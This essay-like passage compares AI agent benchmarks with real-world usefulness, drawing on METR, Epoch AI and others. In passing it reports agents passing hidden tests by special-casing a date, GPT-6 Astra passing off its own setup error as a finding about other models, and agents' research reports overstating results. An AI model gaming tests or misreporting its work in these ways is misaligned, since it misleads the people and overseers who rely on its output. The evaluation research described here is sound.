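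The hidden test for the calendar program that crashes on 29 February might create an event on 29 February 2028. An agent could then pass by adding a special rule for that year. The program would still crash in 2032, so a maintainer would reject the fix, and so would a grader using a good list of criteria.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The older Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified before many developers stopped relying on that test. FrontierCode deliberately uses hard issues, so agents would score lower on it even if only the hidden tests counted. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much requiring good code lowers scores. Cognition could separate the two effects by publishing the share of each model's patches that pass the hidden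 tests, regardless of code quality.

FrontierCode's criteria also have to be written before the agent starts, so they cover only the faults their writers expected, whereas METR's maintainers could object to anything they saw in a patch. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, rated FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench to measuring whether maintainers would accept a patch, but its scores would be easier to trust if maintainers also reviewed a sample of the graded patches without seeing the grades.

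### Ten jobs in private code

Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. The human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Company tasks are often larger, and their code isn't on the internet for models to learn from.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test that uses private code licensed from companies. One task concerns a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some rely on an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. If the tax service refuses an address, the program must report the problem but still issue the invoice. The instructions describe the result the company wants, and the agent has to use the code and connected tools to find out how to produce it.

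Claude Fable 5.1 did best, completing 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.2%. Each model made eight attempts at every task, but there are only ten tasks. If success depends mostly on the task, the standard error of the top score could be as large as 15 points, so Fable's five-point lead over Astra is weak evidence that it is the better model. The finding that scores are low is more reliable, because no model came close to completing half of its attempts. Even so, the low scores may reflect how Specific Labs chose its tasks, since a test on which every model succeeded would have attracted less attention.

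### Developers who thought they were faster

A benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent saves its user time. METR tested this in a controlled trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

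The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. The maintainers' reviews make it somewhat less surprising. A patch that passes the tests but needs rewriting can take more time to read and repair than it saves, especially for a developer who knows the project well enough to fix the bug quickly.

After the trial, METR ran a small comparison of one model's patches on 18 tasks. The tasks were much larger than SWE-bench's, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, and METR's own reviewers found none of the patches ready to merge. A later experiment with newer tools showed signs that AI now saved time, but many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped least, so METR could not get a reliable estimate.

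The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more for evaluation today, because companies often judge agents by asking employees whether the agents help.

### Browsing and tool calls

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found a similar drop in scores when it tested web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had people judge the results. The agent Browser Use had a reported success rate of about 89% on WebVoyager, an older browsing test, but it completed only 30% of the new tasks. OpenAI's Operator did best with 61%. Most of the other agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

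The older test also used live websites, so simulation can't explain the drop. It covered only 15 sites, and a basic agent that relied on web search could solve about half of its tasks. An agent could score well on it without being able to handle forms, filters and menus on unfamiliar sites.

The best scores on two newer live-web tests, ClawBench and EverydayBench, are lower than Operator's 61%, which shows that a high score on an established browsing test is still a poor guide to an agent's chance of success on an arbitrary website. The scores can't be used to measure how quickly agents have improved at browsing, because each test has its own tasks.

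Tool-use rankings raise the same doubt. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. It notes that rankings on function-calling tests can diverge from how well models reportedly perform in real use. Many of these tests check only whether a model writes the correct request for a tool. In real use, the agent also has to choose among many tools, read messy results and recover from errors, so a model that writes correct requests can still be a poor agent. But user reports are a weak standard of comparison. The developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, even though they had just finished the work.

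### One employer's work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested agents on work that its own employees do. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

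Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The unmet 35% may contain the hardest parts of the work, and Epoch AI would have rejected or returned every result if an employee had submitted it.

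Astra's pilot experiment on other models shows how partial credit can mislead. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the experiment worked, but a reader who trusted the report would have learned something false. Fable 5.1 made the more ordinary mistake of producing a chart so crowded that its point was hard to see, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow.

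In November, Epoch AI published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong reports that none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking an agent to check itself would not have caught these problems.

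This is the clearest case so far of two models with nearly equal benchmark results and very different results at work, but it doesn't show that Fable is the better worker in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but describes it as bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's work includes a lot of coding and data analysis, which may favour Fable.

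A general index can average away such differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. An employer would probably do better to look at scores for the kind of work it needs. Even those scores have limits, since the two models later tied on Epoch AI's own tasks in October.

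The finding that no model met the standard on any task may also understate what agents can do. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators drop each task once an agent masters it, the remaining tasks will always make agents look unready, however much of the job they have taken over. Keeping mastered tasks in the published results would show how much of the work agents can already do.

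Epoch AI also tested agents on research with a measurable outcome, asking them to invent an AI training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' reports also overstated their results. The same models' coding scores, which were close to the maximum on some tests, would have been a poor basis for predicting a figure as low as 15%.

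### Abilities that benchmarks missed

Scores can also understate what agents can do in practice. A test of 17-line bug fixes can't show that an agent can write a whole program. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code. Carlini's C compiler was an earlier example of a whole program written by agents.

Rebuilding software suits agents unusually well because the existing program shows nearly everything the new one should do. An agent can try an input on both programs, compare the outputs and correct its own version, thousands of times if necessary, without asking a customer what she meant. These projects therefore show that agents can now do very large jobs, which short tests could not show, but the jobs still have the clear targets that make a narrow test easy to grade.

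Agents have also improved at paid freelance work, where conditions are less favourable. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, and in 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored barely higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks but much higher on this one, a gain that the other benchmarks alone would not have shown. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

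In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### What the tests leave out

OpenAI points out that people wrote the bug reports in SWE-bench as part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, in which either side could ask what the other meant. The reports were never meant to be complete instructions, but a benchmark removes the conversation around them. If the designers leave the instructions vague, the tests may fail a reasonable solution, but if they make everything explicit, they remove a large part of the job.

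Longer simulations such as SWE-CoWork cover unstated requirements better, because the agent has to get them from simulated colleagues. But real customers often change their minds when they see the first version, and simulations rarely include this.

Maintainability is much harder to test. FrontierCode's criteria can catch code that ignores a project's conventions, but the problems with a bad design may appear only when someone tries to change the code a year later. A longer simulation won't measure this if the simulated company resets after each task, as in TheAgentCompany, because the agent never has to change code it wrote earlier.

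Designers could test maintainability by having agents add a series of features to the same program. They could start one copy from an agent's earlier patches and another from human patches, then compare how many of the later features work and how long they take to add. Vending-Bench already lets the effects of business decisions accumulate, but whether someone else could take over the business affects neither the score nor how the simulated customers behave.

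Agents also don't choose their own task in narrow tests. A SWE-bench agent gets one report and has to change the code, while a programmer may decide that a bug isn't worth fixing or that five complaints have one cause. Hong and her colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

Vending-Bench gives the agent more freedom, because nobody tells it whether to look for a supplier, change a price or wait. But every choice serves one goal that the designers picked and can measure in dollars. The value of a research question, by contrast, may not be clear until long after the work is finished. Even after a simulated year, a person would have to judge whether the agent had chosen a good question.
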